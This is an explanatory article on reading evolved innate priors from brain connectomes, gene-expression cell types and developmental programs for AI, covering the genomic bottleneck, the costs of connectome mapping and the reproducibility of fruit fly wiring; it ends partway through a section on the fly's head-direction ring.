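# Reading Evolution's Priors from Brain Maps: Connectomes, Cell Atlases and Developmental Programs as Sources for AI

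## What evolution built into brains and what copying it would mean

An innate prior is structure that a brain or an artificial neural network has before experience and that makes some things easier to learn than others. Over several hundred million years, natural selection has built many priors into animal nervous systems. They account for much of what a young animal does soon after birth and much of the speed with which it learns the rest. Engineers give AI systems some priors too, but they usually start a network from random settings and have it learn the rest from data. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers have therefore proposed taking the missing structure from biology, using maps of how neurons connect, which cells brains contain and how brains grow.

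### Neurons, synapses and genes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre to further neurons. A synapse is the junction where the signal crosses from one cell to the next, and synaptic strength is how strongly a signal in one neuron affects the next. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. An artificial neural network loosely copies this scheme. It consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight, which corresponds to synaptic strength. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network does its task well.

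The inherited instructions for building a brain are in the genome, the DNA that nearly every cell of the body carries. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for making a protein, and a cell expresses a gene when it reads it out and makes its product. A liver cell and a neuron have the same genes but express different ones. Neurons differ from one another in the genes they express, and researchers sort them into cell types by gene expression, shape or connections. Gene expression also affects wiring, because the proteins on a growing neuron's surface help determine which cells it forms synapses with.

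Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome and owes little to clever learning algorithms. The slides for Zador's lecture *Critique of Pure Learning* give examples. A rescued beaver builds dams even though no parent taught it to. Two related species of mice dig different burrows, and swapping the pups between mothers showed that the difference is genetic. Rat pups already have a rudimentary map of space when they first explore outside the nest at two and a half weeks old.

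Such cases establish that the structure exists but don't show what form it takes. The beaver might have a ready-made motor programme for stacking sticks, or it might find picking up sticks rewarding and learn the rest. An engineer who wanted to copy the beaver would need to know which.

### Five parts of an evolved prior

Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, breaks the brain down as one would an artificial network. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he listed an architecture, a learning algorithm, initial weights, and training signals, some of which switch on only at particular stages of development.

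Architecture is the large-scale plan of which regions exist, how many cells and layers each has, and which regions send fibres to which. Engineers already use such priors. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of it.

Plasticity rules determine how a synapse's strength changes with activity, and are the brain's counterpart of a learning algorithm. Nobody has settled which rule the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, uses. Marblestone considers it an open question whether the cortex does something like backpropagation, the method that trains most artificial networks by working out how much each weight contributed to an error. Researchers are still proposing new candidates. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) set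 three tests for any answer: it must approximate a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm, run on known anatomical circuits, and explain the mechanism in detail.

Reward signals, which here include other innate training signals, define success for the learning parts of the brain. Survival and reproduction come too late in life for an animal to learn from them, so evolution had to supply nearer targets such as warmth, food and play. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a subtler signal, an innate detector in infants for one object setting another in motion. The object that causes the motion is usually a hand, so infants can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so infants can then use hands to learn to follow someone's gaze.

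The developmental schedule specifies when each region matures, when its synapses change most easily, and which training signals are active at the time.

Initial wiring is the pattern of specific connections between neurons, and their strengths, before experience changes them. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Mice that had to learn this response by trial and error would seldom survive their first attempt.

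These parts overlap. A finer description of architecture begins to include initial wiring, and a reward signal comes from a circuit that itself needs wiring. The distinction still matters for copying a brain, because a map that shows one of these parts well may not show another at all.

### What the search cost

Natural selection produced these parts over many generations by keeping the variants that worked. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) uses an estimate of the computation involved to help forecast how much it might take to train an AI system with an economic impact like that of the industrial revolution. This estimate, called the "evolution anchor", is the total computation that all nervous systems performed from the earliest neurons to modern humans.

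The estimate multiplies three guesses. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that some 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any moment, and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing about 10,000 FLOP per second. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer.) The product is

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

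Worms count as the typical ancestor because they are so numerous. By Cotra's figures, today's nematodes together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, somewhat more than all living humans combined.

For copying, the relevant comparison is between the computation in evolution's search and the computation in a single lifetime. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra told Daniel Filan (2021) that a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in all, which is roughly what training would take if someone could write down the baby's learning algorithm. The evolutionary search takes 10¹⁷ times more. Cotra thought the lifetime figure too optimistic for real engineering, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, and Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the adjusted median as 10²⁸ FLOP. The evolutionary search still takes ten trillion times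 more than that.

Critics have challenged the evolutionary estimate from both directions. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, pointed out that it counts neurons but leaves out their environment. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating that environment, which could take a trivial amount of compute or more than everything else, depending on how much detail intelligence needs to evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to estimate how much compute this would add but made little progress. They instead took the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and converted it to computation at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain. This gave upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate.

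The 10⁴¹ FLOP figure estimates how much computation one blind search used, and so how much might be saved by reading off its result. It is not the amount of computation that intelligence requires. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast, and Scott Alexander's post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that even the resulting timeline, centred on the 2050s, is no longer plausible because AI has moved faster.

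### Three places to read the result

Engineers could look for what evolution built into brains in three places. The first is the finished wiring. A connectome maps the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them, and an engineer could in principle build a network with the same connections. The second is the developmental program that builds the wiring, meaning the genes each cell type expresses and the steps by which the brain grows. The third is the activity the wiring produces. Experimenters record neurons while an animal sees or moves, and engineers can then train an artificial network to respond as those neurons do.

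The developmental program is closest to what evolution selected, but researchers still have to work out what it builds. Wiring and activity are closer to something an engineer can use, but in an adult animal both already reflect a lifetime of learning, and the data don't show which connections were there before learning.

### The genome is too small to list the wiring

A DNA sequence uses four letters, so each base pair carries 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs:

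3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes.

Now suppose the genome simply listed the brain's connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is a little over 10¹¹. With 10¹⁴ synapses, naming the partner at each one takes

10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

That is about 600,000 times the size of the genome, without counting the strength of each synapse. In his lecture, Zador rounds the shortfall to a factor of a million and calls it the genomic bottleneck. Even if neurons connect only locally, choosing among 100,000 neighbours takes 17 bits per synapse, and the list still runs to more than 200 terabytes. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with brains. As Marblestone told Patel, a good deal of it goes to running a cell at all, which is why humans share so many genes with yeast.

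Small animals don't have this problem. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Listing every synapse at 9 bits per partner would take about 63,000 bits, less than a thousandth of the size of its genome, so evolution could in principle have specified each connection separately.

The genome must specify a human brain's wiring through rules. A wiring rule compactly describes which neurons connect, usually in terms of their cell types or the genes they express. For a brain with 1,000 cell types, a table could list, for every ordered pair of types, the probability that a cell of the first type connects to a cell of the second. The table would have a million entries and fit in a megabyte at one byte each, however many neurons the brain had. Zador and Alex Koulakov have tried the same kind of compression on artificial networks, with some success.

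The genome's size also limits how much of an adult connectome evolution can specify. Writing one down would take hundreds of terabytes, and the genome can account for less than one gigabyte of that. The rest comes from chance and experience. Chance probably has a large share, since genetically identical fruit flies differ in how the cells of one of their learning centres connect.

The rules are short but hard to read. Anyone can download the human genome, but nobody can work out from the sequence how a cortex will connect. The rules take effect through proteins and through cells that move, divide and touch one another, so reading them requires a model of all that machinery as well as the sequence. Inferring the rules from the finished wiring is also difficult, because many different rules could produce much the same wiring.

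### Learning and steering subsystems

Parts of the brain need not share the genome's limited space evenly. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which would make the allocation very uneven. In this account, the learning subsystem acquires its content within a lifetime. It consists of the cortex, the striatum (a deep structure involved in choosing actions), the cerebellum at the back of the head, and related parts. Innate drives, reflexes and reward signals belong to the steering subsystem, which is mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that governs functions such as hunger, temperature and mating.

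Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, puts more than 90% of the human brain by volume in the learning subsystem and holds that this subsystem's outputs are useless to the animal until it has learned something. This is a weaker claim than the old blank slate, because it allows the cortex an intricate innate architecture, its own plasticity rules and a detailed schedule of sensitive periods. It excludes only initial wiring that already does something useful.

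This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. Newborns' movements seem to come mostly from below the cortex, but newborns are hard to study. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether they really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn. The cortex also has a broadly similar structure everywhere and yet handles vision, language and planning, as one would expect of a general learner given different inputs. Byrnes also applies the genome arithmetic to the cerebellum, whose 50 billion granule cells are more than half the neurons in the brain, and finds it hard to believe that the genome specifies each one's connections. But Byrnes's confidence comes chiefly from how many facts the hypothesis has seemed to explain, which is difficult for anyone else to check.

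Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would probably reject the division, since they think the cortex comes with specialised innate modules. Zador's 2019 paper treats the brain as a whole and does not divide it this way. On Byrnes's view, there would be little point in copying a newborn's cortex synapse by synapse, and the exact wiring worth copying would lie in less than a tenth of the brain. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, the cortex has innate wiring worth copying too.

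### Reward functions as compact storage

Marblestone accepts Byrnes's division, at least as a working picture, and concludes that evolution stored most of what it found in the brain's training signals. These include reward signals, which a reward function computes from an animal's situation. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone argued that AI research has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but has neglected training signals, which are mathematically simple in most AI systems. On this view, the brain has a great many training signals, specific to the species and to the part of the brain they train.

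The idea is attractive because reward functions take up so little room in the genome. Patel suggested in the interview that one reward function takes about one line of code, so evolution might need only a thousand lines. At 80 characters a line, that is 80 kilobytes, about a ten-thousandth of the genome.

A short rule can do a lot because the learning subsystem extends it. Marblestone's example is a spider. The steering subsystem needs only a crude innate detector that triggers a flinch when something small, dark and fast moves towards the body. Part of the amygdala, a learning structure deep in the brain, then learns to predict the flinch a moment ahead from whatever the cortex currently represents. Because the cortex learns the concept of a spider, the predictor comes to respond to the word "spider", or to being told that there is one on your back. The genome therefore doesn't need to encode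 the concept of a spider or specify which neurons will represent it.

Patel objected that a line of code is short only because it calls on other code, and a rule about spiders needs a working visual system to call on. Marblestone granted that the steering subsystem has its own, largely innate visual system, so he expected much of the genome's brain-building information to go into wiring up that subsystem. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) supports this expectation with counts of cell types. The 80-kilobyte figure therefore leaves out the largest part of the information, and nobody has measured how large that part is. In a rival account, less training is needed because of priors in the architecture. Marblestone mentioned a project, based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's work, that aims to cut the training a vision system needs by building in assumptions about objects,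 for instance that surfaces bound them and that nearer objects hide those behind them.

Marblestone considers Byrnes's theory far from validated in its details. According to the *Asterisk* essay, testing it without a more unified map of the brain would be a somewhat undirected search, and even with very large new mapping projects the work would probably take more than a few years.

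## How a connectome is made, what it costs and what is being mapped

The finished wiring is the most direct of the three places to look for evolved priors. The first connectome, which mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* and its 302 neurons, appeared in 1986. The largest, of the 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, appeared in September 2026, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, a page from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that made the worm map and helped to lead the fly project. Every complete connectome so far, including these two, was made with electron microscopes. Whether anyone can map a mouse, with about 70 million neurons, now depends less on the microscopes than on the labour of correcting the software's reconstructions from their images.

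### From tissue to traced neurons

Mapping a connectome destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, stain it, and cut it into sections 30 to 40 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. They photograph each section with an electron microscope, which uses electrons instead of light. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 200 to 300 nanometres, and the finest branches of a neuron are much thinner than that. The images typically have voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, that measure 4 × 4 nanometres across the section and 40 through it. Some laboratories instead scan the surface of a thicker piece, etch away a few nanometres with a beam of ions, and scan again.

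*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) calculates how long three such systems would take to image the 500 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain.

| Electron microscope | Price each | One microscope, one mouse brain | $100 million of microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated transmission microscope (2020) | $250,000 | 1,500 years | 3.75 years |
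| Scanning microscope with 61 beams (2024) | $4 million | 438 years | 17.5 years |
| Transmission microscope with a steered beam (2024) | $500,000 | 140 years | 0.7 years |

The last row assumes a projected speed, but imaging a mouse brain is now feasible. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, and imaging one with $100 million worth of the fastest microscopes would take about 1,700 years.

Cutting the tissue causes more trouble than these figures suggest. Sections fold, warp and go missing, and a gap breaks every fibre that crosses it. In *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that nobody had traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue at least one millimetre long on every side. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres.

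Software then stitches the images together and lines up each section with the next. For the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex published in 2025, this meant aligning almost 28,000 images, according to *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, from the US National Institutes of Health.

The next step is to work out which voxels belong to which cell. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe one of Google's main tools for this, the flood-filling network. This artificial neural network starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same object, filling a neuron from the inside. It can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge pieces of different neurons. Merges do more damage because they give a cell connections that belong to another. Developers therefore often set the network to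 stop where its prediction is uncertain, which produces many splits, and use a second program to join the fragments.

PATHFINDER, a newer Google system, puts more work into joining fragments. It lists the ways they could fit together and scores whether each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. On axons (the long output fibres of neurons) in mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method. Adding synthetic neurons to its training data has since improved its speed and accuracy further.

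Making a connectome also requires finding the synapses. Fibres that touch each other often don't form a synapse, so contact alone is weak evidence of a connection. Synapses have a recognisable structure in electron microscope images, and a trained neural network can find them and identify the cells on either side. The images show little about the molecules involved, such as which signalling chemical a synapse releases or which receptors receive it, so they show where the connections are but are a poor guide to their strength.

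### Why proofreading takes so long

Proofreading corrects errors in automatically traced neurons. People do most of it, inspecting the three-dimensional shapes, rejoining neurons that were wrongly split and separating those that were wrongly merged. In the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which holds more than 200,000 cells, proofreaders made over a million manual fixes to trace about 1,500 neurons thoroughly, or roughly 700 fixes per neuron.

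Teams can't fully check a large reconstruction, according to *Autoproof* (2025), so they work towards a target level of completeness. One common measure is the share of synapses that belong to neurons complete enough to identify. Proofreaders can then start with the fragments that carry the most synapses and leave thousands of tiny twigs unattached.

Software can do part of this work. *Autoproof* offers a way to make 90% of the merges with 20% of the effort, and its automatic joining saved about four person-years. The tracing method in *Probe-EM* (2026) cut proofreading time by 33.4%. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) and a successor have begun to test whether large language models can proofread. False merges remain hard to undo, and new methods for finding where to cut, such as *ContactCut* (2026), were still appearing in November 2026.

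These savings vary widely. Cutting proofreading time by a third would hardly make it more feasible to map a mouse brain. PATHFINDER's developers estimate that it could speed up proofreading by as much as 84 times relative to earlier projections for a mouse brain, which would make mapping one far more feasible. However, that figure is an upper limit based on a sample of cortex.

### Swelling the tissue and using light

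Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes and can show specific proteins, but their resolution is lower. Expansion microscopy compensates by enlarging the tissue. A technician soaks the tissue in chemicals that form a gel, anchors the cells' proteins to the gel, breaks down whatever holds the tissue together, and adds water. The gel swells evenly, moving the proteins farther apart.

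Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, turned this into LICONN, a method for tracing every neuron in a block of tissue. They used three interlocking gels to swell mouse brain tissue about 16-fold in each direction. Their microscope could separate points about 280 nanometres apart across the image and 730 in depth, which corresponds to about 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue. They then stained all protein to make whole cells visible, and imaged nearly a million cubic micrometres (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre) in 6.5 hours. At that pace one microscope would need about 390 years to image a mouse brain, about as long as the multi-beam electron microscope in the table.

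To test whether people could follow the fibres, the team used mice in which a few neurons made a fluorescent protein. Two people traced 37 stretches of axon, 0.88 millimetres in all, without seeing the fluorescence, and made one error. This small sample gives a rate of 1.1 errors per millimetre. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about four kilometres of axon, so tracing all of it at that rate would produce more than four million errors.

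They also trained a flood-filling network on the images and compared its output with 99 fibres traced by hand. The first pass merged no separate fibres but wrongly split fibres in 413 places. Automatic joining reduced the splits to 31, though it attached some dendritic spines, the small knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit, to the wrong place. The team judged this accuracy comparable to the best results from electron microscopy.

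LICONN adds molecular detail that an electron microscope can't supply directly. Antibodies marked proteins found only at excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, or only at inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. On the spiny branches the team examined, about 90% of the inputs were excitatory. A network trained on these labels could locate excitatory synapses in tissue that had not been treated with antibodies. Other antibodies marked gap junctions, which are direct channels between cells, in this case support cells called astrocytes. However, annotators could not trace about 7% of spines to a parent branch, and the swelling damages some proteins so that antibodies no longer recognise them. The largest block was only 22 micrometres thick.

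PRISM, from the non-profit E11 Bio, addresses the tracing errors. Payne and colleagues compare ordinary tracing to following a black-and-white underground map, where it is easy to take the wrong line at a crossing, and their method to colouring the lines. They made 18 variants of a protein that fills the whole cell, put the gene for each into a harmless virus, and injected the mixture into a mouse's brain. Each neuron took up a random few of the viruses, usually three to six, and so made its own combination of proteins, which serves as a barcode. They then swelled slices of the tissue five-fold and applied antibodies in seven rounds to read the barcodes, along with five proteins found at synapses.

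Barcodes help software trace cells in two ways. During tracing, a sudden change of barcode marks a boundary between cells, which prevents merges. Afterwards, a program rejoins nearby fragments with matching barcodes, even across a gap in the tissue. Together, these steps let software trace eight times as far before making an error as it could with single-colour images.

The improvement applies only to neurons that the viruses reached. PRISM also has a coarser resolution than LICONN, at about 35 nanometres across and 80 in depth, and doesn't yet trace the unlabelled cells in between. Payne and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with a stain for all tissue in future. The number of barcodes may also be a limit. Eighteen proteins allow 262,143 combinations, so at least 260 neurons in a whole mouse brain would share each one on average. The program can tolerate some sharing because it matches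 only fragments that lie close together, and 36 proteins would give 69 billion combinations.

A cheaper way to cover a whole brain is to label only a few neurons and trace those. According to *SkNeXt enables topology-guided neuronal reconstruction from petabyte-scale microscopy data* (2026), proofreaders check separate branching trees and can ignore the packed tissue around them. The result shows where a neuron's fibres go, but it is not a connectome, because the cells at the other end of most synapses are invisible.

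### What a map costs

The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen sharply per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the first worm connectome at about $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million for all 302. It estimates roughly $100 per neuron for recent maps of larval zebrafish, although those maps were still being proofread. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion.

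The labour on the male fly gives another way to estimate the cost. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of one person's work:

166,700 neurons ÷ 44 person-years ≈ 3,790 neurons per person-year

70,000,000 neurons ÷ 3,790 ≈ 18,500 person-years.

At the fly's rate of about half an hour per neuron, the labour for a mouse brain would occupy a thousand people for eighteen and a half years. A mouse neuron would need longer than that, because its axon is far longer and gives software more places to make mistakes. If labour instead grows with the volume of tissue, the fly's 44 person-years would become between 290,000 and 1.3 million for the mouse. The range is wide because Payne takes the mouse brain to be about 6,500 times larger than the fly's, while Collins and colleagues give nearly 28,600.

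The best-known budget lies between the two calculations. It comes from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity. In Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, the estimate for one mouse brain by electron microscopy breaks down as follows:

- Imaging costs $300 million over five years.
- Alignment and tracing by software cost $400 million a year for two years.
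- Proofreading costs $7 billion to $21 billion over 7 to 15 years.

If a proofreader costs $100,000 a year, the proofreading budget would pay for 70,000 to 210,000 person-years. Payne puts proofreading at more than 95% of the total cost. On these figures, its share is about 86% at the bottom of the range and reaches 95% only at the top, but it is the largest cost throughout. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain held for a whole brain, the proofreading bill would fall to between $80 million and $250 million.

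Storage estimates vary more. Payne cites a figure of more than $1 billion to keep one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud, whereas Collins and colleagues calculate about $940,000 for hard disks. Part of the difference comes from voxel size. Collins and colleagues assume cubic voxels 18 nanometres wide, which produce 86 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The finer voxels of current electron microscopy would produce about nine times as much. Either way, a project would probably compress the images as they arrive.

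In December 2024, E11 Bio set a target of cutting the cost of a mouse connectome 100-fold within five years. If proofreading is 95% of the cost, eliminating it would cut the total about 20-fold, and the rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper microscopes and more efficient tracing. Payne expected each map after the first to cost tens of millions of dollars, perhaps as little as $10 million.

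For inferring evolved priors, the price of later maps matters more than the price of the first, because researchers would have to compare animals of different ages, and several of the same age, to separate innate wiring from the effects of learning and chance. At the Wellcome price, nobody could pay to map a second mouse brain.

### What is being mapped

The next complete brain map will probably be of a larval zebrafish. In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues reported that several groups had imaged whole larval zebrafish brains at synaptic resolution and finished the automatic tracing. A year later, Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming. A forthcoming paper with Harvard would give the structure and molecular cell types of a whole larval brain, the first such dataset for any vertebrate. Google has already released a preliminary version of Fish Fire&Wire,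 which combines the wiring of one larva with recordings of activity from the same animal. Larvae also suit the search for priors because they have had far less time to learn than an adult fly or mouse.

The largest mouse pilot has been a plan to map 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. That is a fiftieth of the brain and ten times the size of any earlier map at this resolution. The pilot is part of BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme that NIH started in 2023, and Mindplex's *First map of neural connections of a mouse brain* puts the pilot's funding at $33 million. Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, who led it, called it a "prequel" to a whole mouse brain. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two of the Harvard grants behind it, as part of billions of dollars of cuts to the university. The two grants had provided over $4 million in the previous year,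 according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Harvard offered to cover up to 80% of lost funding until June 2026, and the researchers considered moving the grant to another institution. When Google reported on the fly connectome in September 2026, it still listed a map of part of the mouse brain as a future project.

Neither the hippocampus project nor the finished map of a cubic millimetre of cortex covers the hypothalamus or brainstem, where Byrnes's division would put most of the exact innate wiring.

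Plans for mapping the whole mouse brain are less definite. The Allen Institute in Seattle leads an NIH-funded centre that is building an electron microscopy pipeline to do it. In May 2026, the institute's connectomics page described the method as ready to apply to a whole mouse brain "in the coming year", but gave no date for a proofread map. NIH expects a longer wait. Its May 2026 call for proposals, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, allots the first five years of a ten-year programme to developing the technology, with brain-wide mapping to follow in the next five, "if not earlier". Grants under this call could start as late as July 2028 and run for three years, so some of the preparatory work may continue until 2031. The call offers about $10 million in its first year, less than a hundredth of the annual cost of proofreading under the Wellcome estimate.

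E11 Bio's schedule is more ambitious and has already slipped. Payne predicted a mouse connectome by light microscopy within five years of December 2024, with both the volume imaged and the number of barcodes growing ten-fold each year. A mouse brain is 50,000 times larger than the 10 million cubic micrometres covered in the pilot, and five ten-fold increases would multiply the volume by 100,000, so the plan leaves almost no room for delay. Payne promised the first preprint for early 2025, but E11 Bio did not release the full details until that October.

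Cautious predictions have also been wrong in this field. In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, dismissed mapping the wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre of brain as "asking for the impossible". More than 100 scientists did it 46 years later (The New York Times, 2025).

Some of the researchers best placed to map a mouse brain have chosen other work. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the 2024 map of a female fly's brain, now runs a $19 million effort to make electron microscopy available for smaller comparative projects. In an interview in The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock described it as an alternative to another "Mount Everest" of a connectome. A search for innate wiring needs comparisons between animals, but cutting out small blocks of tissue severs the long fibres that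 link distant regions.

The announced goal for monkeys and humans is a coarser map. Projects under the NIH call must reach single synapses in mice, but in primates they need only show which regions send axons to which. The Allen Institute considers electron microscopy of a whole human brain impossible because of the amount of data. Collins and colleagues calculate that even with coarser 18-nanometre voxels, the data would fill 206 billion gigabytes and cost about $2.3 billion to store on hard disks. The institute's human project instead combines antibodies, tissue swelling and light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin plane at a time, to follow the larger axons through the white matter, the bundles of fibres that join distant regions. The institute already has centimetre-scale datasets and hopes to map most of the large axons in the coming years. Nobody has yet followed a single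 axon through human white matter from its cell to its target.

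## What the fruit fly connectomes show about innate circuits

The fruit fly is the most complex animal whose nervous system has been mapped from end to end. Several teams have mapped different flies, so researchers can check which parts of the wiring recur between animals. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah et al., *Nature*, 2024) describes FlyWire, a map of a female's brain with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps et al., 2026) maps about 160,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of another female. The nerve cord is the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord and controls the legs and wings. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett et al., *Cell*, 2026) describes the male map, which has 166,700 neurons of 11,710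 types. An older map, the hemibrain, covers about half of a female's brain.

### Why repeated wiring points to genes

Two flies have different experiences, and chance affects how each brain develops. If the same connection appears in both, its cause must be something they share, most likely the genome. The two halves of one brain have the same genes and nearly the same experience, so they differ mainly because of chance during development and mapping errors. If two animals differed much more than the two halves of one brain do, individual experience or genetic differences would probably explain the extra difference.

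In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared the two sides of the FlyWire brain with each other and with the hemibrain. They grouped neurons by cell type and counted all the synapses from one type onto another as a single connection.

| Measure | Two sides of one brain | Two different brains |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between connection strengths | 0.97 | 0.80 |
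| Share of connections that recur | 59–61% | 53% |
| Cell types with a different number of cells | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 3 |
| Average size of the match for a 30-synapse connection | 31 synapses | 29 synapses |
| Size of the weakest quarter of those matches | 21 synapses or fewer | fewer than 13 synapses |

The gap between the columns is modest, and part of it exists because the hemibrain's edges cut off many neurons. An earlier study of the fly's sense of smell, *Information flow, cell types and stereotypy in a full olfactory connectome*, found that neurons of one type varied as much within one brain as between two brains.

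Strong connections recur across hemispheres much more reliably than weak ones. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 16% chance of appearing on both sides of FlyWire, while one with more than ten synapses appeared in the other hemispheres over 90% of the time. These stronger connections make up about a sixth of the total but contain 79% of the synapses.

The exact number of synapses in a connection is less dependable. One in twenty of the hemibrain's 30-synapse connections had only one or two synapses in FlyWire. Some of this difference comes from mapping mistakes. Schlegel and colleagues modelled these mistakes and found that they could explain about 65% of the variation in strength between the two sides of FlyWire. They advise against treating a difference of 30% or less as meaningful. The genome therefore seems to determine which cell types connect strongly, and roughly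 how strongly, but not the exact number of synapses.

Comparing maps also exposed errors that were invisible in a single map. The hemibrain team had proposed 5,235 cell types based on shape, but Schlegel and colleagues could not find 1,651 of them in FlyWire. Most of the missing types probably reflected quirks of one animal. Schlegel and colleagues now define types by comparing brains: neurons belong to one type if each of them resembles the same set of cells in a second brain more closely than it resembles anything else in its own. Types defined this way have lasted better. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the male study, revised the types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment* (Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues, 2026) has since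 assigned types to about 13,000 neurons in the female nerve cord by aligning it with two male cords, using only the pattern of connections.

More direct evidence comes from changing when a gene is active. Fly neurons descend from a fixed set of stem cells, each of which produces its daughter cells in a fixed order. Cachero, Mitletton and colleagues (2026), in *A global molecular code for birth order and neuronal identity in Drosophila*, measured gene expression in about 300,000 neurons from developing nerve cords. They found 17 transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. The pattern of these proteins marks a neuron's place in the birth order, whichever stem cell it came from. They then made the neurons of one lineage produce one of the proteins, Broad, outside its usual time window. The number of neurons did not change significantly, but some of their branches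 shrank and others grew. The lost and gained branches resembled those of cell types already in the connectome.

These results fit the genome arithmetic. Naming one neuron among 139,255 takes about 17 bits, so a list of FlyWire's 54.5 million synapses would fill about 116 megabytes. The fly genome has about 180 million base pairs, or 45 megabytes. A list of connections between types is much shorter. When Berg and colleagues compared the male and female central brains, they had 8,258 types and, after dropping the weakest connections, 721,000 connections between them. Naming a pair of types takes about 26 bits:

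721,000 × 26 bits ≈ 19 million bits, or about 2.3 megabytes.

That is about a twentieth of the genome, and rules based on lineage and birth order could be shorter still. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the genomic bottleneck may work through this kind of compression, with the genome approximately specifying strong connections between cell types and leaving weak ones largely unspecified.

### A compass in a ring

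The fly tracks its heading with roughly 50 compass neurons in the central complex, the brain's navigation centre. Each neuron occupies one segment of a ring-shaped region, and only the neurons along one arc are active at any moment. When the fly turns, this patch of activity moves round the ring by about the same angle, so its position gives the heading.

The wiring keeps the patch of activity in place. Compass neurons excite their neighbours through intermediate cells and inhibit cells farther round the ring. The excitation keeps the active cells firing, and the inhibition stops a second patch from forming. This lets the ring hold a heading in the dark, when the fly can't see landmarks.

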